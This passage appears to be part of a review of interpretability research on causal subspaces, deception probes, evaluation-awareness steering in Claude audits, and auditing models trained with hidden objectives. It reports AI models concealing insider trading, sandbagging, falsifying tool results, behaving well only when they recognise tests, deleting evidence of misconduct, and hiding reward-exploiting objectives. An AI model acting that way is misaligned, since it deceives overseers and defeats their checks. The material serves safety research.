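The second predictor, value probing, needs no swaps once DAS has found the subspace. A linear classifier learns to read the variable's value from the subspace, and the score is the probability of the most likely value:

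score = max over v of p(V = v | activation in the subspace)

If an activation lies about halfway between "first name" and "second name", the score is low and the method predicts an error. Neither predictor needs examples of wrong answers, which is useful when a model rarely makes mistakes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in its answer. The other uses a linear probe, trained on right and wrong answers, to predict correctness from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

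Besides IOI and prices, the tasks were naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and concealing knowledge of Harry Potter. In the last task, the model receives an instruction to act as if it knew nothing about the books, then a passage and a question about which book it comes from. An answer counts as correct if it reveals no knowledge of the books, so this task measures whether the model follows the instruction rather than whether its answer is factually accurate.

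They then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency or the wording, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. They fitted all the methods only on familiar inputs. The table gives AUROC (0.5 for guessing) before and after one change to each task. They calculated confidence in four ways, and the table gives the best result in each setting, which somewhat favors that method.

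| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| Countries, examples all from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
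| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 |

On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks. But when the inputs changed, counterfactual simulation scored highest in eight of ten cases, and its average AUROC was about 14% higher than that of the earlier methods.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence depends on how much the change disrupts the model. When both example cities were in Vietnam, Llama still named the right country 89% of the time, and both methods scored 0.93. When the cities were in Suriname, accuracy dropped to 72% and the confidence method's score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

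Some of the improvement comes from probing the causal variable instead of the last token. On IOI with Chinese names, a correctness probe trained on the causal variable scored 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the probe at the last token. But on prices in a different currency, moving the probe to the causal variable only raised its score from 0.63 to 0.69, well below the 0.86 for counterfactual simulation. The swaps seem to add information that a probe trained on the familiar inputs misses.

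The method also needs a way to recognise the answer in the model's output. It scored 0.86 by extracting the "yes" or "no". A simpler version that compares the outputs token by token, without extracting an answer, scored only 0.62 with the new currency, no better than confidence. Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate an answer for every swap, which is why Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

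### Wrong answers that arise in the usual way

Counterfactual simulation can detect that an answer did not come from the expected variable, but it cannot independently check whether the variable's value is true. If a model confidently represented Kyoto as a Chinese city, inserting that value while the model processes the question about Lyon would produce "China". This would match the model's answer about Kyoto, so the method would predict that the answer was correct.

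The method did no better than confidence on familiar multiple-choice questions, which Huang and colleagues attribute to an incomplete algorithm. The variable they used is the position of the chosen option, which doesn't capture how the model solves a problem in algebra or international law. This may help explain the result, because a model can handle the format perfectly and still choose the wrong option.

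Huang and colleagues also compared each subspace's score on the swap test (its IIA) with how well it predicted correctness. Subspaces with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as the IIA approached 100%. Some subspaces in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables in these subspaces easily whether or not its final answer is right.

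### The arithmetic-truth subspace

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* found a more serious mismatch when models judge whether arithmetic is correct. It used DAS on three instruction-tuned language models and found what looked like a subspace for "arithmetic truth". Intervening on this subspace could correct the models' wrong judgements.

The researchers then trained probes to find out what the subspace contained. On new samples, a probe for the true answer performed at chance, while a probe for the model's own prediction was perfectly accurate. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* concludes that the subspace encodes a bias towards one prediction or the other rather than truth.

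Four made-up cases show how such a subspace could correct a model. The last two columns give the values we would expect if the subspace represented truth and if it represented the model's prediction, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false".

| Case | Equation | Actually true? | Model's judgement | If it represents truth | If it represents the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 + 15 = 52 | Yes | True | 1 | 1 |
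| B | 37 + 15 = 54 | No | False | 0 | 0 |
| C | 48 + 27 = 75 | Yes | False | 1 | 0 |
| D | 48 + 27 = 76 | No | True | 0 | 1 |

If we copied the subspace from A into C, either kind of subspace would supply a 1, so the model's judgement of C would change from "false" to "true". The correction works because the model judged A correctly and both equations happen to be true. It does not require the model to represent the correct sum of 48 and 27 anywhere.

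We can distinguish the two explanations only if the source is an equation that the model misjudges. If we copy C into B, a truth subspace should supply a 1 and change the judgement of B to "true", whereas a prediction subspace should supply a 0 and leave it at "false". If we copy D into A, a truth subspace should change the judgement of A to "false", whereas a prediction subspace should leave it at "true".

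Probing requires cases like C and D for the same reason. On A and B, truth and prediction are identical, so a probe can't show which one a subspace represents. Researchers often train DAS only on questions that the model answers correctly, as in the study of months and weekdays. This makes it easier to find how the model gets correct answers, but it removes the cases that could distinguish a correct intermediate value from the answer the model is about to give.

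The proportions of the four cases also matter. If a subspace contains only the model's prediction, and the model is right 80% of the time, a probe could reach about 80% accuracy on truth just by reading the prediction. The chance-level result therefore suggests that the model's predictions were a poor guide to truth on the held-out samples. If a model labels almost every equation true, a probe for its prediction can also score well by always giving the same output. Equal numbers of all four cases would avoid both problems.

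On equations that the model gets wrong, no single variable can both represent truth and fully determine the model's answer. The model answers A and C differently, so a variable that determines its answers must have different values in the two cases, but a variable that represents only truth must have the same value in both. Because DAS selects a subspace for its effect on the output, a researcher looking for the truth can easily find the model's answer instead. Unlike the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, this subspace tracks the model's prediction on ordinary inputs.

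### Truth elsewhere in the activation

Despite the arithmetic result, the models may have had information about the truth. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained separate probes on the same activations to predict the correct answer and the model's own answer. On two-option versions of difficult reasoning questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat was right 50.9% of the time, while the probe for the correct answer was right 72.8% of the time.

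They then moved each activation along the prediction direction until the two probes agreed. If t is the output of the truth probe, p is the output of the prediction probe and u is the prediction probe's weight vector, the edit is

h_new = h + ((t − p)/‖u‖²)u

Applying a version of this edit at six layers raised the model's accuracy to 70.8%. Park and colleagues conclude that the model contained knowledge that it was not using. Alternatively, the truth probe may have partly learned to answer the questions itself, and the edit may have passed its answers to the model. The weak transfer between datasets somewhat supports this explanation. Probes trained on MMLU raised accuracy on the reasoning questions only to 54.0%, and probes trained on the reasoning questions lowered accuracy on MMLU from 63.6% to 61.6%.

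Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers. When the model was about to write a wrong digit, their probes could recover both that digit and the correct one from a single activation.

They explain this with a model in which the network estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it down. If the digits to the right contribute 0.97, the correct carry is 0. A slightly noisy estimate of 1.02 would give a carry of 1, so the network would write a digit one too high. The activation would still show that the estimate was close to the boundary. Wen and colleagues combined this with the sum of the digits in the column to detect and correct some mistakes during generation. So the full activation can contain information about the correct answer even if a subspace selected for controlling the output does not.

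For harder arithmetic, a model's activations may contain little information about correctness that a linear method can find. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "37 + 15 = 52". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes on later layers separated true from false statements well when there was one operation, but much less well with two or three. When they prompted the model to judge whether a three-operation equation was correct, the probe's AUROC was only 0.59 at the layer they examined. This prompt also changed the direction the probe learned.

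Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' answers, so on equations that a model judges correctly, a truth probe could be detecting the model's judgement rather than the truth. The low scores on harder equations do not rule out a nonlinear representation of truth or one at another token. But a model has to produce an answer even if it has not computed the right one, so a search based on changing the output will tend to find the answer the model gives.

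### Reasoning around the subspace

In the arithmetic study, prompting the models to reason step by step corrected their mistakes. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports that the correction bypassed the causal subspace and did not repair what the subspace encoded. A natural explanation is that once a model has written out an intermediate result, later tokens can attend to it and no longer depend on the model's initial prediction.

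Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in controlled arithmetic tasks. Intervening on the written reasoning changed the final answer, but intervening on the model's first pass through the problem did not. The written reasoning was therefore part of the computation and not just an explanation added afterwards.

This does not happen in every task. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning, and that probes can decode it at that point. Perhaps models bypass their first guess mainly on problems they cannot solve without writing down the steps. Either way, a subspace that controls direct answers may have little influence when the same model reasons aloud, so researchers need to repeat the swap test with the prompts they intend to use.

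### Causal effect and meaning

A successful swap justifies the claim that a subspace influences the answer, at least for the inputs and prompts tested. Calling the subspace "truth" would also require its value to match the truth when the model is wrong, and the same swaps would have to rule out the possibility that it represents the model's prediction instead. Testing a deception probe similarly requires cases where deception occurs without its usual accompaniments, or the reverse.

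Reading the right concept from an activation is not enough either. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) studied how language models calculate the number of days between two dates. A probe on Gemma 2 2B explained 98% of the variation in the day of the year. Removing the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as removing random directions. Removing a four-dimensional subspace found with DAS at the same layer reduced accuracy from 42% to zero.

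The probe had found information about dates that the model did not seem to need at that location. A similar probe on Pythia 1.4B explained 95.6% of the variation before the model was trained. The DAS result shows that the model depended on the other subspace for this task, but not, by itself, what that subspace's four dimensions represent.

The SAE experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* measured the same gap for a true/false probe on Gemma 2 9B. Removing the features that the probe shared with the model flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

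*Position*, a 2026 paper on causal claims in interpretability, argues that interventions can establish cause and effect without necessarily letting researchers predict behaviour on new examples. Huang and colleagues used both the swap test and a comparison of their predictions with known answers in each new setting to establish that their variables had predictive value. People need some checked answers from the setting where they intend to use the method to tell how far to trust its scores.

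## Detecting deception and awareness of being tested

A model that gives a false answer may have made a mistake, or it may represent the right answer but give a different one. Safety researchers want to detect the second case from the model's activations. They also worry that a model might behave well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. They have used directions learned from labelled examples for both problems. It is hard to know what such a direction represents, as it was for the subspace that tracked models' judgements of arithmetic instead of the truth.

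### Probes for strategic deception

In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Their main training set, for Llama 3.3 70B, consists of paired examples with the same true scientific fact as the model's response, but one prompt tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be dishonest. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two from the activation at each token. A second training set uses short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. A third probe uses one question, "Are you being deceptive?", and takes the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No".

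Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested whether probes trained on such simple material could detect deception in more realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. The probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses when the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. The 1% rate applies only to ordinary chats, and could be higher for honest responses in tense situations.

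In the main training set, both responses in every pair state a true fact, including the one labelled deceptive, so a probe can separate them just by detecting traces of the instruction. It may also detect disobedience, since stating a true fact breaks an instruction to be dishonest. Training left out the last five tokens of each statement, which probably weakens this second cue because an unfinished sentence could still turn out to be false.

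### Lies, personas and square brackets

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, including three from Apollo, on models playing characters who deny established facts. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each question, they collected a true answer from the model acting as an ordinary assistant and a false one from the model in character.

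Most probes could tell these answers apart, but so could anyone who saw only the prompts, because every false answer followed a persona prompt and no true answer did. So von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same persona prompt and ran the probes again. They also built three tests that set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer the more likely one.
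- Persona belief: the prompt states that a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but does not ask the model to repeat it.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

The table shows the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for Apollo's probes and three others. Cundy and Gleave's probe was trained on true and false answers to identical prompts. Cooney and colleagues ask the model afterwards whether it lied, and their probe reads the activation at its reply. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks the answers the wrong way round.

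| Probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Apollo, single question | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Cooney and colleagues | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
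| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of Apollo's main probe fell from 0.862 to below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The score of Cundy and Gleave's probe, which could not rely on the prompt in training, hardly changed. This is good evidence that the instruction is a large part of what Apollo's main probe detects. On the compliance test, Apollo's main probe rated the correct answer as more honest in only 17% of comparisons, as we would expect if it had also learned the second cue.

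It is less clear that these are failures to detect deception. A model is not trying to mislead anyone when it plays a flat-earther because the prompt asked it to, or when it writes "[11]" to satisfy a formatting rule. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They accept that role-play is not a clear case of deception, but chose this definition because the user reads the same falsehood either way. A probe for strategic deception could reasonably fail to flag the flat-earther role-play, but it should not score the falsehood as more honest than the truth.

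The new probe in the last row was trained on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements. In a third of its training examples, the prompt required the wrong answer, which separates truth from compliance and likelihood. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 is more informative because the probe was trained without personas. However, the probe detects false statements, and a model can also deceive by leaving something out. Von Klinski and colleagues also expect that other accidental cues remain. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

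### A high AUROC and few detections

AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a monitor has to use one that keeps false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini models that used tools under pressure and sometimes falsified their results. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% at the 2% threshold.

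Even a 2% false alarm rate per turn is high for an agent that takes many turns. If false alarms were independent, a harmless 20-turn task would have a 33% chance of raising at least one.

The researchers replayed Gemini's records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The probe must therefore have detected something about the text, such as a mismatch between a tool's output and the agent's report, and not Gemini's intention to deceive. It could still be a useful monitor, but using it is closer to having a second model review the record.

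Giving probes fewer dimensions can make them rely less on accidental cues. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) recorded a model's activations while it adopted various personas, then defined a small subspace for deception using the main directions in which the activations differed between personas. Probes restricted to this subspace transferred better between datasets than probes on the full activation. However, the first of these directions separates harmless personas from harmful ones, so a probe that relies on it might flag a villain who tells the truth and miss a pleasant assistant who lies.

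### Two prompts and a steering vector

Anthropic used supervised directions in a different way in its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The audit included honeypots, which are artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. Over 80% of the time, its output stated that it seemed to be in a test. It took no misaligned action in 100 scenarios, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11%. The new model may have been better behaved in general or better at spotting tests.

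To investigate, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* derives vectors from pairs of short prompts. One pair consists of "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Another describes the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, or simply as having a conversation with a user. The vector is the difference between the activations at the last token:

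v = h(test prompt) − h(real prompt)

Subtracting a multiple of this vector should make the model treat its situation less like a test:

h_new = h − αv

The auditors did this at every token and measured how often the model still mentioned a test and how often it misbehaved. They used four such vectors and ten SAE features. Four of the features, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content", had become more active on misalignment tests during training. The auditors found the other six less systematically, for example by looking for features that resembled the contrast vectors.

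All 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Their effect on its conduct varied by test.

| Test | Mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

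For most directions, the rate on honeypots was 5% or less. In one scenario, the model learned that a compliance scan was about to uncover its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. It normally refused. After the auditors suppressed the "testing" vector, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal response had not mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of being tested can affect a model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention it.

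Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways. On research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases, far more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any suppression. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training reacted much more strongly to suppression and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, which also suggests that the final version's improvement was partly genuine.

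### What the control vectors rule out

A large enough push in any direction might make a model misbehave. As a control, the auditors suppressed ten random SAE features with the same strength as the chosen ones. Suppressing the random features produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so the rate of 8 or 9% for some directions is unlikely to be due to chance or general disturbance. It did reduce how often the model mentioned tests, though by less than suppressing the chosen features did, so general disturbance probably accounts for part of the reduction seen with the chosen features.

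The random features are a better control for the SAE features than for the contrast vectors. The auditors gave every SAE feature the same length but multiplied the contrast vectors by a common factor, which left them with different lengths. A contrast vector could therefore have pushed the model harder than any of the random features. The auditors also chose strengths that produced visible effects without obvious damage and discarded garbled responses, but a coherent response can still come from a model that reasons less carefully. In the example with the deleted files, the model did not reason aloud about the deletion, which Anthropic found unusual and thought might reflect degraded reasoning.

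A direction might also combine test awareness with something else, such as attention to ethics. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrast prompts do not refer to good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. Activations can also differ in ways that the prompts do not mention. Fiction differs from reality in more ways than whether someone is running a test, and harming people in a story is not wrong in the same way. Another useful control would be a direction for a different concept that matters to the model's decisions, such as formality or caution, with its strength adjusted to change ordinary responses by the same amount.

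The SAE features helped test whether the directions matter when nobody is steering, which the contrast vectors could not do. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses to the honeypots from the earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. They therefore explain little of the ordinary variation in behaviour, even though suppressing them can change that behaviour. Comparing features across training also identified "Fake or suspicious content" without anyone having to propose it beforehand. In longer simulated audits, suppressing either this feature or the vector for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. In one audit, the model acknowledged that using certain data violated the rules and used it anyway, so suppressing the feature had not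 just made the model overlook the problem.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), a study from outside Anthropic, found a similar side effect. It built a steering vector by averaging the differences over 16 pairs of prompts, then steered a 64-layer model on 176 harmful tasks for agents. Mentions of testing, which the vector was supposed to reduce, fell from 14.0% to 11.0%, while refusals fell from 31.0% to 23.1%, a slightly larger relative drop. Changing selected neurons instead reduced awareness far more at similar refusal rates, so much of the drop in refusals under steering probably had a cause other than reduced awareness of being tested. Steering all the layers at once made the model produce incoherent text.

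Longer prompts can still differ in ways unrelated to testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and compares natural conversations with questions from benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The conversations and the questions usually differ in topic and format, so a direction that separates them could represent either of those differences. A model could also recognise a benchmark question without inferring that someone is testing its conduct.

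### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic continued to look for test awareness in later models but emphasized unsupervised tools more. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that monitored transcripts during training using SAE features for concepts such as deception and test awareness. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 often showed awareness of being tested and did not always state it.

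By then, Anthropic also had a method that translates activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both copies learn from the reconstruction error, so nobody has to name a concept in advance. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated its situation as a test without mentioning it. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other methods.

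Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies this method to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, an early version of the model internally treated the situation as a test and behaved well. In others, it judged the environment to be fake and took an unauthorised action. Test awareness can therefore make a model behave better or worse. If a model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake, suppressing its test awareness should improve its behaviour, and a test may make it seem more dangerous than it is.

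The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, do not distinguish these two cases. A language model scored each audit transcript for whether the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 had a high score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card hardly estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The Sonnet 4.5 audit at least tried to measure this. The 43% also cannot be compared with Sonnet 4.5's rate of over 80%, which counted spoken awareness on a different set of prompts.

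Researchers can measure part of the effect without looking inside the model. In a tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a sentence to one honeypot stating that it was part of a benchmark that measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This method avoids artificial activations, but the added sentence may also remind the model that cheating is wrong. A prompt also cannot reliably remove a suspicion that the model already has, which is the main reason to try steering.

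### Steering without a causal model

None of these studies tested a full causal abstraction. The deception probes only read activations. Anthropic's steering experiments intervened on activations, but had no high-level model to predict the effect of each intervention. The auditors expected suppression to reduce mentions of testing and perhaps change behavior, which is a much less specific prediction than the ones tested with DAS.

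Steering can also push an activation to an unnatural value along a direction, whereas an interchange intervention copies the value from a source activation. Suppose that real conversations have a value of about 2 along some direction and tests a value of about 5. Subtracting 6 moves a real conversation to about −4 and a test to about −1, values that may never occur naturally. An interchange with a real conversation as the source would set both to about 2. The combination of coordinates could still be unnatural, but the value of the variable in question would be ordinary.

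A causal abstraction would need a variable for whether the model treats the situation as a test, and a rule for how this variable and the temptation in the scenario determine what the model does. Auditors would then need matched scenarios, some that the model treats as tests and some that it treats as real, and would swap the variable's value between them in both directions. If the rule is right, inserting a test's value into a real scenario should make the model more careful without changing its ability to do the work. Rare misbehaviour would make the resulting score hard to interpret. If the model misbehaves in only 9 of 100 scenarios after a correct swap, its behaviour after a swap that does nothing would still match the rule's prediction in the other 91.

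There is also a large gap in scale. The DAS experiments on prices, months, cities and hiring all used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Von Klinski and colleagues stopped at 70 billion because of the computation required, and Anthropic does not publish the size of its Claude models. A contrast vector takes two runs of the model on short prompts, while DAS needs thousands of labelled pairs and has to pass gradients back through the later layers. Only Anthropic and those it gives access to can compute those gradients for Claude. The labels may be harder to obtain than the computing power, since nobody can simply write down whether a model treats a scenario as real.

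## Looking for a hidden objective that nobody has named

DAS can test a variable only after someone has proposed it. Without a proposed variable, researchers can't choose pairs of inputs that differ in it or predict the output after a swap, so they have no loss to minimise. Contrast vectors also require someone to suspect the concept and write prompts for it. This is a serious limitation in a safety audit, because the worst problem may be one that nobody suspects.

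### A rule with an exception

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for one variable does not rule out a second cause. Suppose a shop's model decides on refunds, and its activation contains two numbers:

r = 1 if the customer returned the item within 30 days, otherwise 0  
t = 1 if the message contains the phrase "as we discussed", otherwise 0

The model grants a refund if r + t > 0.5. Researchers propose an algorithm with a single variable, r, and test it on messages without the phrase. DAS finds the direction (1, 0), and every swap gives the predicted answer, so the IIA is 100%.

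Testing on a random sample of real messages would help only a little. If one message in 1,000 contains the phrase and half of all returns are late, a swap fails only when the base contains the phrase and the source is a late return. That happens once in 2,000 swaps on average, so a test of 1,000 swaps has about a 61% chance of finding no failures. Even one or two failures would not stand out, because a good score for a language model is often only 85 or 90%.

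The researchers would be right that the model represents and uses r, but wrong to conclude that nothing else decides refunds. Only a perfect score on every possible message would justify that conclusion, and nobody can test them all. The hard part is thinking of the phrase. Once somebody suspects it, they can easily test it by running DAS with a late return without the phrase as the base and a late return with the phrase as the source. DAS will then find the direction (0, 1).

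### Training a model to hide its objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, including Sam Marks, built a model with a secret objective and asked other researchers to find it. They published the results in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model was a version of Claude that tried to please reward models, which score a language model's responses during training in place of human raters. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the team invented 52 biases of reward models and taught Claude about them. These included preferences for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong, and for a variable naming style that Python programmers normally avoid.

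*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes the training in more detail. The original team first trained the model on synthetic documents that described the biases. They then trained it with example responses and reinforcement learning to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. One of the 52 biases was a very low score for any response admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so concealment also served the objective.

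The team left five biases out of the second stage. The model had read about them but was never rewarded for exploiting them. If it exploits them anyway, it has probably learned a general objective and not just a collection of habits.

A hidden objective is harder to discover than a single trigger. A researcher who noticed chocolate in a model's recipes could propose the rule "if the user asks for a recipe, add chocolate", and DAS might well confirm it. Researchers could confirm dozens of such rules without learning that they had a common cause.

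### Four teams

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

The audit used several kinds of evidence, including SAE features, which showed activity related to the hidden objective even on innocuous questions. But the SAE had an advantage, because Anthropic had trained it on the model's own activations, including activations on the synthetic documents. An outside auditor might not have access to the model's activations or the documents.

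The model concealed its biases only when writing as the assistant, and some behavioural tests exploited this. When auditors made it write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases. When they asked it to continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% did.

Auditors could also look through the training data with semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact words. The documents described the biases openly, so a search prompted by one odd behaviour could uncover the others. Marks has since cited semantic search as a good baseline in this game.

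The contest shows that extra access helped, but not which kind, because each team had either both the weights and the data or neither. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have mattered.

### Repeating the audit

AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer, which human auditors cannot do. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave an agent the same task, with tools for chatting with the model, searching the data and inspecting SAE features. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the guess and confirmed it.

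A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both interpretability and semantic search were key to success. However, the researchers had developed the agent on this same model, so it may succeed less often on others.

The 2025 replication trained Llama 3.3 70B on pairs of better and worse responses instead of using reinforcement learning. The new model also exploited the held-out biases, which a version trained only on good examples did not do reliably. The new model concealed its objective better than the original did. Having it write as the user or continue a third-person description almost never exposed the objective.

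Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then examined an SAE that someone else had trained on ordinary chats with the original Llama. They looked at the 20 features with the highest total activity on the token that opens the assistant's turn. One was active exactly where the model exploited a bias, such as when it gave a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the training documents that described the biases.

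This is good evidence that the behaviours share something inside the model, but weaker evidence that an auditor would have found the objective this way. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so its usual label would not suggest reward models. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know.

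### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One model is too few to compare auditing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half from 40,000 documents that described it.

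A second round of training taught all the models not to confess. It used either ordinary fine-tuning on responses that contained no confession or KTO, a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after KTO.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table gives the average success rate over all 56 models, with 16 audits of each.

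| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. A second language model writes many varied prompts, and the agent receives all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the tools worked no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

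SAEs provided little benefit for any group of models. The SAE tool collected the most active features on 50 general prompts and removed those that seemed incoherent. It did help with one model, which had been trained on documents and then given ordinary fine-tuning not to confess. This model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits without extra tools and in 8 with the SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. But forced openings and text completion with generated prompts each succeeded 15 times, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded 14 times.

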